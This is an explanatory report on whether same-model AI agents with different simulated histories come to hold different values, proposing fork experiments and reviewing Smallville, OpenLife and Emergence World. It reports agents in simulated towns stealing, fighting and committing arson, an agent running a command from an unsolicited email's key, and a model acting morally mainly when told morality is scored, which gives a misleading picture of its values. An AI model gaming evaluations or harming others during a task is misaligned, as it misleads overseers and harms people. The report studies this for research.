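# Whether different simulated histories give same-model AI agents different values and high-stakes choices

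## Same-model agents and the histories they accumulate

Same-model agents are AI agents that run on the same language model weights and differ only in the text each receives. Researchers place groups of them in simulated towns and online communities and let them run for days or weeks. Each agent accumulates a history, which consists of the events it encountered in the simulation that remain in its memory.

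Suppose two copies of one model, named Ana and Mira, start in two copies of the same simulated town. Each is described as a sociable baker in her thirties who is careful with money and has a friend called Daniel. In Ana's town, Daniel borrows her savings, lies about where they went and leaves her unable to pay for flour. In Mira's town, Daniel pulls her out of a flooded cellar and spends three days helping her repair the shop. After two simulated weeks, a drought sets in. A stranger comes to each baker's door and asks for half of her stored water, which would leave her short before the next delivery.

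If Ana refuses to hand over the water and Mira agrees, two weeks of experience may have given one model two sets of values. But Ana might care about strangers exactly as much as Mira does and expect this one to be lying. The difference could also be due to chance, since a language model picks its words partly at random and a second run could reverse both answers. Or both might hand over the water, Ana with a bitter remark about Daniel and Mira with a grateful one. Their histories would then have changed how they talk, but this choice would reveal no other difference. The question is which of these happens, and whether the answer changes as helping requires a greater sacrifice.

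### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training and normally doesn't change afterward. The model keeps nothing between calls, so Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, calls it a "stateless text generator". A language-model agent is such a model run in a loop by ordinary software. At each step, the software assembles an input and sends it to the model. It treats the reply as an action, such as walking to the bakery or voting on a proposal, carries out the action in the simulated world and records the result. Verbs like "decide" and "remember" are a convenience when applied to such agents, as Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) note of their own wording in *Generative Agents*.

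Copies of a model literally share the same weights. In 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which develops Claude, answered complaints that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Clinton said that the model is a static file, which tens of thousands of identical servers load and never alter. Two agents in a simulation are two streams of requests to the same file. Nothing Daniel does to Ana changes the weights, and the server that produces Ana's next sentence may produce Mira's a second later.

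Whatever separates the two agents therefore has to reach the model as text. Du writes the loop as a pair of formulas, which in simplified notation are:

action = π(input, R(memory, input), goals)

new memory = U(memory, input, action, feedback, reward)

Here π is the model with its fixed weights, R is the procedure that reads from memory, and U is the procedure that writes to memory and tidies it. When Ana and Mira have the same goals and meet the same stranger, only the memory term in the first formula differs between them. If their choices differ by more than chance, the difference comes from R(memory, input).

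The second formula shows how a small difference can grow. U takes the agent's own action as one of its inputs, so an agent's decisions partly determine what its memory will later contain. If Ana stops lending money after the first week, her memory will never contain a repaid loan. Du describes this feedback as the source of both the strength and the brittleness of agent memory, because one bad entry can distort the store for many later steps.

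Some systems let experience alter the model. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, distinguish memory stored as text from parametric memory, stored in the weights, and latent memory, stored in the model's internal states. An agent that stores its past by updating its weights becomes a different model, so comparing two such agents would mean comparing different models. Memory here means stored text about past events, some of which the software places in the model's input when the agent next acts.

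### How events get into the input

The best-known design comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built for 25 agents, all running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The basic unit of memory is the observation, a time-stamped, plain-language description of one event, such as "Isabella is setting out the pastries" or "the refrigerator is empty." An agent soon has far more observations than the model's input can usefully hold, so a retrieval step selects the few that seem relevant to the current situation.

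The software also builds what Park and colleagues call reflections on top of the observations. The model scores each new event for importance. When the recent scores add up to more than a set threshold, which happened two or three times per simulated day, the software gives the model the agent's 100 latest records and prompts it for general questions they could answer. The software then collects the memories relevant to each question, prompts the model for insights and stores these as new memories. Later reflections can draw on earlier ones, so "Daniel has not repaid the loan" might become "Daniel is unreliable", and some days later "Ana has learned to be careful about whom she helps". Because the last version no longer mentions Daniel, it is more likely to be retrieved when a stranger comes to Ana's door.

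The input also includes a self-description. At regular intervals the software searches the agent's memory for its core characteristics, its current occupation and its feelings about its recent progress in life, and the model summarizes the results in a short paragraph. Many later prompts begin with that paragraph and the agent's name, age and traits. A past event that isn't retrieved for a given choice can therefore still affect that choice if it has already changed the self-description.

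For the invented case of the stranger, the two inputs might look like this:

| Part of the input | Ana | Mira |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the town, available actions | Same text | Same text |
| Name, age and starting traits | A baker in her thirties, sociable, careful with money | Same, apart from the name |
| Self-description | Has grown guarded since losing her savings | Feels she owes a great deal to her neighbours |
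| Selected memories | Daniel lied about the money | Daniel came back for her in the flood |
| Present situation | A stranger asks for half of her water | Same text |

History fills only two of the five rows, and much of it can be lost before it reaches them. Systems that summarise older text to save space suffer from what Du calls summarization drift, in which each round of compression drops rare details and leaves a more generic past. In Du's example, an agent handles 50 user interactions a day, and a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly may survive one summary but be gone by the third, within a week. Daniel's theft could likewise shrink to "some difficulties with a friend". If Ana and Mira then behave alike, the reason may be that the betrayal never reached the model on the day of the drought. The summaries could also make the agents more alike in a subtler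 way, because the same model writes both and may describe two very different fortnights in much the same even-tempered prose.

*Too Human to Model* (2025), a critique of language models in social simulation, describes an example in which 100 agents talk every year about whether to adopt a new technology. To make their behaviour continuous over time, the modeller has to store what each agent has heard with time stamps, make the relevant parts retrievable and explicitly prompt the agents to use them when deciding. The paper compares this work to a narrative editor's. Any finding that history changed an agent therefore partly reflects how somebody chose to store and present that history.

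### Model, persona and history

Two agents in a simulation can behave differently because they run on different models, because the experimenter gave them different characters to play, or because different things have happened to them. This report concerns only the third cause, which many simulations mix with the others.

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five parallel towns for 15 days with the same roles and starting conditions but different models. One town ran entirely on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one on Grok 4.1 Fast, one on Gemini 3 Flash, one on GPT-5-mini, and the fifth on a mixture. Each agent accumulated a history through an event log, diaries and a record of its relationships. But comparing the Claude town with the Grok town can't isolate the effect of those histories, because the towns also differ in model. Comparing two agents within the Claude town has a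 similar problem, since one may be a scientist and the other a conflict mediator, and the role stays in the prompt throughout.

Such a role is a simple persona, a character description that the experimenter gives the agent at the start. Smallville's personas were richer. John Lin's was a paragraph describing him as a pharmacist who loves to help people, lives with his wife and son, and thinks well of the old couple next door. Park and colleagues split these paragraphs at the semicolons and entered each piece as one of the agent's first memories. They expected the agent's summary and behaviour to evolve as it accumulated newer memories. Storing the persona as memories blurs the line between persona and history, because John's fondness for his neighbours is kept in the same list as his memory of this morning's breakfast and retrieved in the same way. If John and Isabella disagree after two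 days in Smallville, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from their initial descriptions. Comparing Ana and Mira avoids this problem because they share one description and differ only in what came after it.

A model with no persona or history still has a recognisable default character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose an explanation for it in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict huge amounts of text well, the model has to learn during pre-training to simulate the people and fictional figures who appear there. Post-training then selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. They think it is risky to ascribe values to the model itself but sensible to ascribe them to a character it writes, as one would to a character in a novel. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, identical weights do not guarantee identical values.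 Kulveit (2025), in *The Pando Problem*, gives an imaginary example in which the weights that produce the polite Claude could also support a sneaky character named Fraud.

So there is some reason to expect history to matter. Two weeks of betrayal are evidence about what sort of person Ana has become, and a model that has learned from novels might continue her story accordingly. A model's default character also seems changeable. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of models' internal activity, calls a model's hold on that character somewhat fragile, since deliberate prompting can push the model away from it and certain natural conversations can make it drift. However, neither of these is the same as a history accumulated in a simulation.

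Developers, however, train models to be consistent. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lets businesses give Claude a new name and personality but does not let them tell it to abandon its core identity or principles. It also lists actions that Claude should never take, whatever its instructions. The document describes what Anthropic intends and does not measure how its models behave. If the training works as intended, Ana and Mira might tell different stories about Daniel and still give the stranger the same amount of water.

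### Why the answer matters

Many copies of one model already work side by side. In one experiment, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the security risks of AI, gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum, and had them search 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities and review one another's findings. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that if such agents are in effect one agent, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because they can all make the same mistake.

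The stakes are higher where copies hold power. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to think of its responses as "more like policies than individual choices", because so many people send it similar messages. It also says that people trying to seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and that enough refusals could stop them. It asks Claude to act as one of those "many hands". When human soldiers are ordered to help, some refuse and some obey, partly because they have lived different lives. A thousand copies that all weigh the order in the same way may all refuse, which is the hope, or all comply.

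If history does shift what an agent will do, copies of the same model are less likely to all fail or all behave well. A developer who tests a fresh copy therefore learns less about one that has been working for a month. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, an essay on AI identity, notes that models with a common training history might share misaligned goals and coordinate on them more easily. It adds that if there is no training during deployment, shared memory becomes the main or only place where a particular AI's plans and goals can evolve. Checking whether a long-running agent has changed would therefore require looking at its memory as well as its weights.

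Social scientists have a different reason to care. Joon Sung Park, the lead author of *Generative Agents*, hopes to use populations of agents to preview how people will react to a measure before anyone adopts it. His examples in Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023) include an online forum's response to a campaign against disinformation and the public's response to pandemic rules. Such a preview is only useful if the simulated people can hold different values. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 simulated residents favour a curfew. The split might indicate how real opinion would divide if the residents' histories have led them to weigh safety and freedom differently. But if all 1,000 weigh the two in the same way, the 300 objectors differ from the rest only in their circumstances, such as having a night job, and the poll captures only one set of values.

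## What would count as a difference in values

Two agents can differ in how they talk, their routines, how they treat particular people, what they care about, and what they will give up for it. Finding one of these differences does not show that the others exist.

Suppose an agent called Nora is a carpenter in a simulated village. On the tenth day, the experimenter forks her by copying her with all her memories, then giving the two copies different experiences. In one copy's village, Ben sells Nora rotten timber and keeps the money. In the other, Ben stays up for two nights to help her finish an order.

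| Layer | What differs | A sign in the two forks |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Tone, vocabulary, the subjects an agent brings up | Asked about the weather, the cheated fork answers curtly and mentions damp wood |
| Habits | Routines that the agent repeats | The cheated fork inspects every delivery, even from suppliers with a perfect record |
| Relationships | Treatment of particular people | The helped fork saves Ben a seat at the inn |
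| Values | The weight given to competing considerations | Judging strangers, one fork regularly favours fairness and the other mercy |
| Costly choices | What the agent gives up | One fork still chooses mercy when it has to pay three days' wages |

A value difference is a difference in how two agents weigh conflicting considerations when the facts and relationships in the case are the same for both. A list of endorsed values would barely separate the two forks, because both will probably agree that fairness and mercy matter. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), which models agents evolving under selection, points out that having several objectives does not settle what an agent does when they conflict.

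### Why a different answer is not enough

Any change in a language model's input can change its output. *ContextEcho* (2026) took snapshots of the context that had built up during long coding sessions and asked the same model the same questions from each snapshot. After hours of debugging, even "What's your favorite programming language?" could get an answer quite unlike the model's usual cautious, impersonal one. This is a change of style, and it would be odd to conclude that debugging had changed the model's values.

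Even an action that requires a sacrifice can be misleading evidence of an agent's values. In *HarvestBench* (2026), an agent driving a tractor can use extra fuel to avoid running over animals. Under a neutral briefing, one model treated a pig as an obstacle it could run over without penalty, and drove on. Under a briefing that said moral conduct would be among the things evaluated, the same model used two extra units of fuel to spare the pig at the same spot. Its reasoning began with what a moral agent would do, which *HarvestBench* interprets as an attempt to raise its score. The second briefing gave the model new information about the task, but may not have changed how much weight it gave the pig.

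Nora's forks can disagree for similar reasons. Suppose Ben asks each of them for a loan of 40 coins. The helped fork lends and the cheated fork refuses, but both may follow the same rule of lending to neighbours who will probably repay. They disagree because the helped fork puts the chance of repayment at 90% and the cheated fork puts it at 20%, which is an information effect. To check for it, the experimenter can tell both forks that the village bank will cover the loan if Ben defaults. If the cheated fork now lends, it first refused because it expected Ben to default.

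Next, both forks see Ben take a saw from the common store, and the warden asks who took it. They know the same facts about the theft, but the fork Ben helped keeps quiet and the one he cheated reports him. This is a relationship effect. Gratitude may well be a value, but both forks could value it equally while only one has reason to be grateful to Ben. If both report a thief whom neither has met, their disagreement came from their different histories with Ben.

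Now the village council asks Nora to judge between two strangers. Tomas took an extra sack of grain last winter because his child was ill, while Ilse kept to her ration and went hungry. Nora must decide whether Tomas should give Ilse a sack in spring or the village should forgive the debt. If the cheated fork usually makes Tomas repay and the helped fork usually forgives the debt, neither Ben's reliability nor a debt to Ben explains the difference. But the cheated fork may have learned that people who plead hardship tend to lie, and may doubt that the child was ill. The experimenter should therefore state in the probe that a doctor confirmed the illness, and ask each fork whether it believes this. If the forks agree on the facts and still reach different verdicts, they probably weigh fairness and mercy differently.

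### The comparison in symbols

A simple formula separates the three effects. Let the appeal of an option *a* be:

S(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · cᵢ(a; b, r)

Here cᵢ is how far the option serves consideration *i*, such as fairness, mercy or Nora's savings, given her beliefs *b* and her relationships *r*. The weight wᵢ is how much that consideration counts. The forks can choose differently about the loan because *b* differs, and about the theft because *r* differs. The case of the two strangers is meant to hold both fixed, so any remaining difference should come from the weights. A language model may not contain any such numbers, so researchers have to infer the weights from its choices.

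Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write a change in behaviour as a move from p(a|x,∅) to p(a|x,c), the probabilities of each action on a question *x* before and after the model takes in a context *c*. For two forks with histories *h* and *h′*, the comparison is between p(a|x,h) and p(a|x,h′). One measure of the distance between them is:

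D(x) = ½ Σₐ |p(a|x,h) − p(a|x,h′)|

If one fork chooses mercy 70% of the time and the other 40%, D is 0.3. We can learn almost nothing about D from a single answer from each fork. *ABHBench* (2026), which tests moral decisions in story-based games, therefore samples a model's decision repeatedly to estimate its choice probabilities.

A claim that the forks differ in values should meet three requirements:

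1. **The distance exceeds resampling noise**, the variation seen when one agent with one history answers the same probe repeatedly. If a fork is evenly split, two batches of 20 of its own answers will differ by 15 percentage points or more about four times in ten.
2. **It appears on transfer probes**, which concern people and events found in neither history. Geng and colleagues report that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of debate, but they then asked it the question it had just debated. The result leaves open whether the model would also judge a new dilemma differently.
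3. **It persists when mercy has a cost.** A difference that survives the loss of one day's wages and disappears at a week's may be a real but small difference in values, so the price should rise in steps.

The forks must also receive the same instructions, or they could meet the third requirement for the same reason as the tractor driver. A third fork with an equally long, neutral history unrelated to the probe helps show whether Ben's conduct mattered or any extra two weeks of text would have had the same effect.

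### The case for shallow divergence

One might expect the forks to judge strangers alike, even if they say different things about Ben, because those judgments depend on dispositions in their shared weights. Post-training has narrowed the range of those dispositions, and two weeks of simulated village life is too weak an influence to widen it again.

There is good evidence that preferences are stored in the weights. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks, a probability exercise and a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model completed the message with the coin result that selected the exercise 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 such messages, the version without post-training typically gave the two results about equal probability. Post-training therefore produced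 a preference that appeared even when the model was writing the user's words.

But shared weights guarantee shared values only if the forks' different histories have no effect on how they judge strangers, which is the point in dispute.

The claim that training narrows a model has a mathematical basis. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result of a common training method as:

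π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x,y))

Training multiplies the original model's probability for a response *y* by a factor that grows with the response's reward *r*. A larger β lets training move further from the original model. If every fair answer gets Δ more reward than every merciful one, the odds of a fair answer over a merciful one rise by a factor of at least exp(βΔ). When βΔ is 5, even odds become about 148 to 1.

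This explains a narrow default, but a model with one might still respond readily to context. Dierking and colleagues measured the default and the response to context separately. They trained copies of three models towards one end of each of six cultural-value scales, such as individualism versus collectivism. The copies soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which training had left out. At first they could still answer from the opposite side when told to, but this ability declined with further training. They also mostly lost the ability to recognise which answer the opposite side called for. When the researchers retrained the Llama 3.1 copies on recognition alone, both abilities rose from near zero to over 90%, and the trained default largely remained.

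Two other studies suggest the same. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that current post-training makes models harder to steer through context across three model families. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced the loss of variety in the Olmo 3 models' outputs to their weights, not their reasoning format. All three studies compared differently trained models, so none directly tested the effect of a history.

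This narrowing probably protects some values more than others. Dierking and colleagues deliberately used a one-sided training signal and do not claim that their result describes deployed models. Developers train models hard not to help poisoners, but presumably train them less consistently on whether Tomas should return a sack of grain. A history also influences a model less than an instruction does, since a history of rotten timber includes no instruction to prefer fairness. If an explicit instruction doesn't change a value, such a history probably won't either.

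Yet ordinary context does not always have a weak effect. When Geng and colleagues had Grok 4 read political books and other publications, its stated beliefs on political questions shifted by 27.2%, although nobody was trying to persuade it. But those texts were relevant to the questions, while Ben's timber has nothing to do with Tomas.

### The case for deep divergence

The opposite expectation is based on the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. If a history can change which character the model writes, and each character has its own values, the Nora who was cheated might judge Tomas the way an embittered carpenter would.

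Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested whether a model's preferences change with the character it plays. They trained a probe on the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B to predict which of two tasks it would choose. In the default character, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below matched harmless ones. When a prompt assigned an evil persona, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher. When the researchers pushed the model's activity along the direction the probe had found, the chance of choosing a given task moved from about 5% to about 95% across six personas. The personas thus appear to have different preferences but share some of the internal machinery that produces them. But the experimenters assigned these characters by prompt, and events in a simulation might not select a character as clearly.

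A model can also play a character convincingly without adopting the character's beliefs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin and used probes to measure which statements the models internally represented as true. They induced some roles with a prompt and others with up to 32 first-person biographical questions and answers, which are closer to a simulated history. Both methods changed what the models said but barely changed what they represented as true. Even after fine-tuning on in-character answers, Llama 3.3 70B's representation of outdated beliefs moved only 0.05 of the way along a scale from false to true, and the model defended those beliefs 14.2% of the time when challenged.

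Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. Such training moved false claims about historical evils by 0.28, and the model defended false statements 56% of the time. These findings are only indirect evidence against deep divergence. A model playing Darwin can rely on a well-established fact about DNA, but there may be no equally firm fact about whether Tomas deserves mercy.

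Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, offer a way to reconcile these results. Their persona-region hypothesis is that the space of possible characters, laid out along the internal directions in which characters differ, contains separate regions that a model tends to enter and is hard to move out of. The three regions they propose are the helpful assistant, the evil character of emergent misalignment, and "Aura", a character that claims to be conscious and emerges in some long conversations. On this hypothesis, Darwin would be a role that the assistant performs. They note that a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model pushed more deeply into the character does not.

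In support, they cite models trained on bad medical advice and others trained on extreme sports, which underwent closely related internal changes. They also cite conversations in which a model that had become "evil" was hard to steer back. This evidence is suggestive, but the map of the space comes from one study of three open models and 275 roles, and Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for the regions partial.

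If the hypothesis is right, most histories would leave both Noras in the assistant's region, playing two carpenters with the same values. A history extreme enough to push one fork out would change its answers to many probes at once. If the space is smooth, each further betrayal might shift the weights slightly. An experimenter could test this by giving different forks mild, moderate and severe betrayals and checking whether their choices change gradually or suddenly.

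*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that memory can change an agent's behaviour. The researchers swapped either personas or accumulated memories between agents in a simulated society running on Qwen3.5-122B. Over 20 pairs, each kind of swap moved the recipient's personality test results about 60% of the way towards the donor's, with memory having a slightly larger effect. In one restarted world, an agent kept its own persona but received the memory and conversation history of an agent that had fallen silent. It took no action in 45 turns, whereas it would otherwise have acted 49 times.

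Memory can therefore change an agent's habits and its answers to personality tests while its weights and persona stay fixed. It is less clear that experience caused the change. The donor in all 20 pairs was the same agent, which had a strongly authoritarian persona and had written its own memories, so the transplant may have carried the persona's voice along with the events. Forks avoid this problem because they start with the same persona and past. The intermediate scores also fit a smooth space more easily than sharply separated regions, although personality scores reflect a model's internal activity only indirectly.

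A selected character may not last. *The Assistant Axis* found that how assistant-like a model was depended mainly on the latest user message, and much less on how assistant-like it had been before. Practical requests kept models near their default character, while emotional disclosures moved them away from it. A dry question about grain could therefore bring both Noras back to the same character. But if the software retrieves a record of Ben's betrayal for that question, the betrayal is part of the latest message too.

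### Whose values are they?

Even if the forks meet all three requirements, a sceptic may say that the values belong to a character the model is playing. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes Roberta, who plays the Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. The Queen snaps at a bard whenever he speaks out of turn, while Roberta wants to keep up the pretence and have a good time. Nobody would infer from the Queen's conduct that Roberta hates bards. Likewise, the cheated Nora's severity may belong to the character and not to the model.

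The functional reply is that anything that plays the role of a value is a value. If the cheated fork reliably favours fairness in new cases and gives something up for it, we can predict what it will do by crediting it with that value, and Ilse gets her sack whether or not anyone calls the performance sincere. This reply works only if the disposition is robust, and a role-played one may not be. Roberta, for example, would drop the Queen's manner at once if the other player became upset. If the forks agree again when reminded that the village is fictional, the sceptic's objection applies to prediction too.

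The comparison with Roberta also assumes a player with desires of her own. Gilg and colleagues looked for underlying preferences shared by all the personas they tested and found no clear sign of them. Marks and colleagues leave open whether such a player exists. On one view they discuss, an alien agent wears the assistant as a mask. On another, the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own, so there would be no player whose real values the character could conceal.

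Who would have the values then depends on what counts as one mind. Beckmann and Butlin defend three candidates. A mind might be the model as it runs through one conversation, only the part of that run in which one persona is active, or the machinery that produces a persona wherever it appears. On the third view, one helpful-assistant mind is present on every server running the model. They compare this to a television drama in which captors run several copies of an uploaded engineer at once. The copies know nothing of one another but share his skills, temperament and values, and it seems natural to call each by his name.

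On that view, two Noras who disagree only about Ben's honesty could be branches of one mind that have learned different things. If they had a lasting disagreement about strangers, it would be harder to count them as one mind, since shared values are part of what unites the branches. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) proposes a theory on which people can recognise an AI's character without identifying it as the same individual. An experimenter can likewise show that the forks weigh fairness and mercy differently without deciding how many minds are involved.

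## What long-running simulations have measured

Researchers have run several long simulations of language-model agents and reported that the agents became individuals. In the best-known runs, the researchers recorded what each agent wrote, where it went, how it described itself and which rules it broke. Agents can differ in all of these for reasons other than their histories, and these runs did not compare forks like the two Noras.

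### Ten identical agents on an empty grid

The idea that individuality could emerge among identical agents goes back to *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024), which placed ten agents on an empty grid of 50 by 50 squares. All ten ran on Llama 2, a now long-obsolete model that Meta released in 2023. They started with no personas or memories and differed only in their identifying number and starting position. In each of 100 steps, each agent wrote a message to any agents within five squares, rewrote the short summary that served as its memory, and either moved one square or stayed put.

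The agents soon diverged in style and habits. Although the grid contained nothing, they told one another about caves, hills and a hidden treasure. Neighbours adopted each other's inventions and hashtags. By the last step, Agent 0's memory described an alliance of ten explorers with rotating leadership. Some agents often stayed in place, especially after meeting others, while two hardly ever did.

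The claim about personality comes from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 types with four-letter labels. Takata and colleagues had every agent answer its 93 two-option questions before and after the run. At the start, nine agents were INFJ and one was INTJ. By the end, four were ISTJ, three were ENTJ, and the other three were ESFJ, ESTJ and ISFJ. Even agents of the same type answered some questions differently, and the researchers concluded that all ten had acquired different personality traits.

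This is only weak evidence about values, because the questions are about temperament. One is "Do you often act or speak very quickly without thinking?" A hasty carpenter and a careful one could answer it differently and still agree that Tomas should keep his grain.

The labels also exaggerate small changes. On three of the four scales, the agents began close to 50%, where a few different answers can flip a letter. If any text in an agent's memory were enough to set those three letters at random, eight types would be possible, and ten agents would show about six of them on average (8 × (1 − (7/8)¹⁰)). Five types is therefore close to what random changes would produce.

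Takata and colleagues ran each condition ten times, including a control in which no agent could receive messages. Agents in the control ended up with fewer personality types than those that could communicate, which suggests that conversation added some variety. But ENTJ was the most common type in every condition, including the control. Since nearly all agents began as INFJ, much of the change seems to have come from the agents' own summaries over 100 steps, without any messages from other agents.

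Later work has not settled what such scores mean. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) concludes that models of human personality do not fully capture agents' traits, and leaves open whether an agent's scores predict its decisions. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) reviews the studies that followed Takata's. It describes their evidence for emergent individuality as observational and the mechanism behind it as still implicit.

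### Twelve weeks on the open internet

All three of those researchers also worked on *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a much longer run with current models. Six agents had internet access for about twelve weeks and no assigned task. They wrote essays, built websites, posted on X and talked with one another and with people on Discord. Each call to a model cost money, and an agent that used up its budget counted as dead. Each time an agent woke, the software gave it a self-description that the agent had written earlier and could revise.

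To find out whether the agents were becoming distinct, the researchers converted their texts into lists of 768 numbers that represent content, so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. They then calculated a silhouette score, which for a single text is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here *a* is the text's average distance from the same agent's other texts, and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other agent's texts. A score near 1 means each agent's texts form a tight, separate group, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. For text the agents wrote unprompted by a message, the average score rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting level. For their Discord conversation, it stayed near zero throughout.

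Masumori and colleagues say that the rise reflects each agent's concerns and behaviour and does not show a stable personality. Their caution is justified, because the measure depends on subject matter. The agent uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music, while sami mostly wrote essays, so their texts would differ on this measure even if the two agreed on every moral question. The flat line for conversation may be more informative, because it shows that the agents sounded alike when they took part in the same discussion. A probe that puts one question to all of them might therefore find much less difference than their private writing suggests.

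It is also unclear how much of the separation arose between same-model agents. The agents sami and uro ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, liv and ne ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other two ran on GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 26B respectively. Only two of the 15 possible pairs shared a model, and the published score pools all six agents. The difference in models can't be the whole explanation, since it existed from the beginning and the score started near zero. However, the researchers changed the agents' instructions during the run. In late April they removed a statement that the agent had no independent goals and began to describe it as artificial life. In May they replaced the original budget with an allowance of $15 a day. The agents became more distinct over the same weeks.

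One episode resembles the betrayals in Nora's village. The agent liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent the email. After this and other bad experiences, the agents began to record how far they trusted each contact. Such a record could make an agent harsher towards strangers in general or only store a belief about one sender. To find out which, the researchers would have had to give liv and ne, which shared a model, the same case about a stranger neither had met.

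### Crime in five towns

*Emergence World*, by Akkil and colleagues, recorded more consequential behaviour among agents living in five simulated towns. Each agent started with three credits and needed credits to buy energy. Agents that ran out of energy died. They earned credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on the awards. The software also let them punch one another, set buildings on fire and steal up to ten credits at a time, although their instructions described these acts as criminal.

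The crime totals below come from Akkil and colleagues' website and the rates from their paper.

| Town | Residents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Violations per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead in about four days | 183 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within seven days | 2 | 0.4 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | 0.04 to 4.2, depending on the model |

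The choice of model clearly mattered a great deal. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers instead said the agents were inclined to commit crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personality traits. The timing does not fit this explanation well, because five residents of the Grok town had committed violations by the end of the first day, while the Claude residents committed none in 15 days.

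Differences between agents running the same model are harder to study, because the paper lists violations by agent only for the mixed town. The totals here are the sums of the paper's three columns (violence, theft and arson).

| Agent | Role | Model | Violations | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Resource strategist | Gemini | 114 | 7.8% |
| Mira | Behaviour analyst | Gemini | 102 | 3.1% |
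| Anchor | Conflict mediator | Gemini | 3 | 0.6% |
| Blackbox | Intelligence specialist | Grok | 9 | 1.4% |
| Anvil | Capability architect | Grok | 1 | 0.2% |
| Genome | Agent scientist | Grok | 0 | 0% |
| Horizon | World explorer | GPT-5-mini | 4 | 2.0% |
| Spark | Innovation leader | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0.1% |
| Kade | Risk researcher | Claude | 3 | 0.07% |
| Lovely | Community anchor | Claude | 0 | 0% |

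The three Gemini agents ranged from 0.6% to 7.8%, a wider spread than that among the averages of the four single-model towns. But the agents also differed in ways unrelated to what they lived through, so the spread is weaker evidence than it seems that one model can support very different characters.

The agents had different roles, but these do not explain the pattern in any simple way. Flora's instructions were to use resources to build loyalty or destabilise rivals, and Mira's were to run social experiments on the other residents. Anchor had a peaceful-sounding title but instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontation. This was the plainest invitation to violence given to any of the Gemini agents, yet Anchor was the least violent of them. In the Grok town, the agent with Anchor's role was in a fist fight on the first day.

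The agents also had unequal opportunities to commit violations. Dividing each agent's violations by its violation rate gives about 1,460 actions for Flora, 3,290 for Mira and 500 for Anchor. At Mira's rate, Anchor would have committed about 15 violations in 500 actions, so its shorter record alone does not explain why it committed only three. But an agent that stopped acting early would have missed the worst of the conflict and the provocations that came with it, because Flora's arson campaign grew from three buildings on the fourth day to twelve on the twelfth.

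Flora and Mira also did not act independently. *AI社会实验* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, reports that the two, who were the town's leading Gemini agents, formed an alliance, took power and burned down public institutions before falling out. Mira later cast the deciding vote for her own removal from the town. The pair committed 216 of the 237 violations in the table. Their alliance is better counted as one event than as two separate cases of a Gemini agent turning to crime, and Anchor might have had a similar record if it had joined them.

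Repeating the run would help separate these explanations. If Flora became the chief arsonist every time, her role would be the likely cause. If Flora was the chief arsonist in one run and Anchor in the next, events during the run would be the more likely cause. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and found that the general character of each town was consistent, but they report figures from only one run of each.

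Those figures also conflict in places. The website's total for the mixed town is 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown has 237, and the paper gives Flora 28 arsons in one passage and 56 in another. Flora and Mira committed far more crimes than any other agent on either count, but small differences between the other agents deserve little weight.

### The same resident in two towns

A better comparison is between Kade in the Claude town and Kade in the mixed town, since both had the same role and ran on the same model. In the Claude town, Kade took 1,826 actions and committed no violations. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home and twice set fire to the library. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and stole from her twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions.

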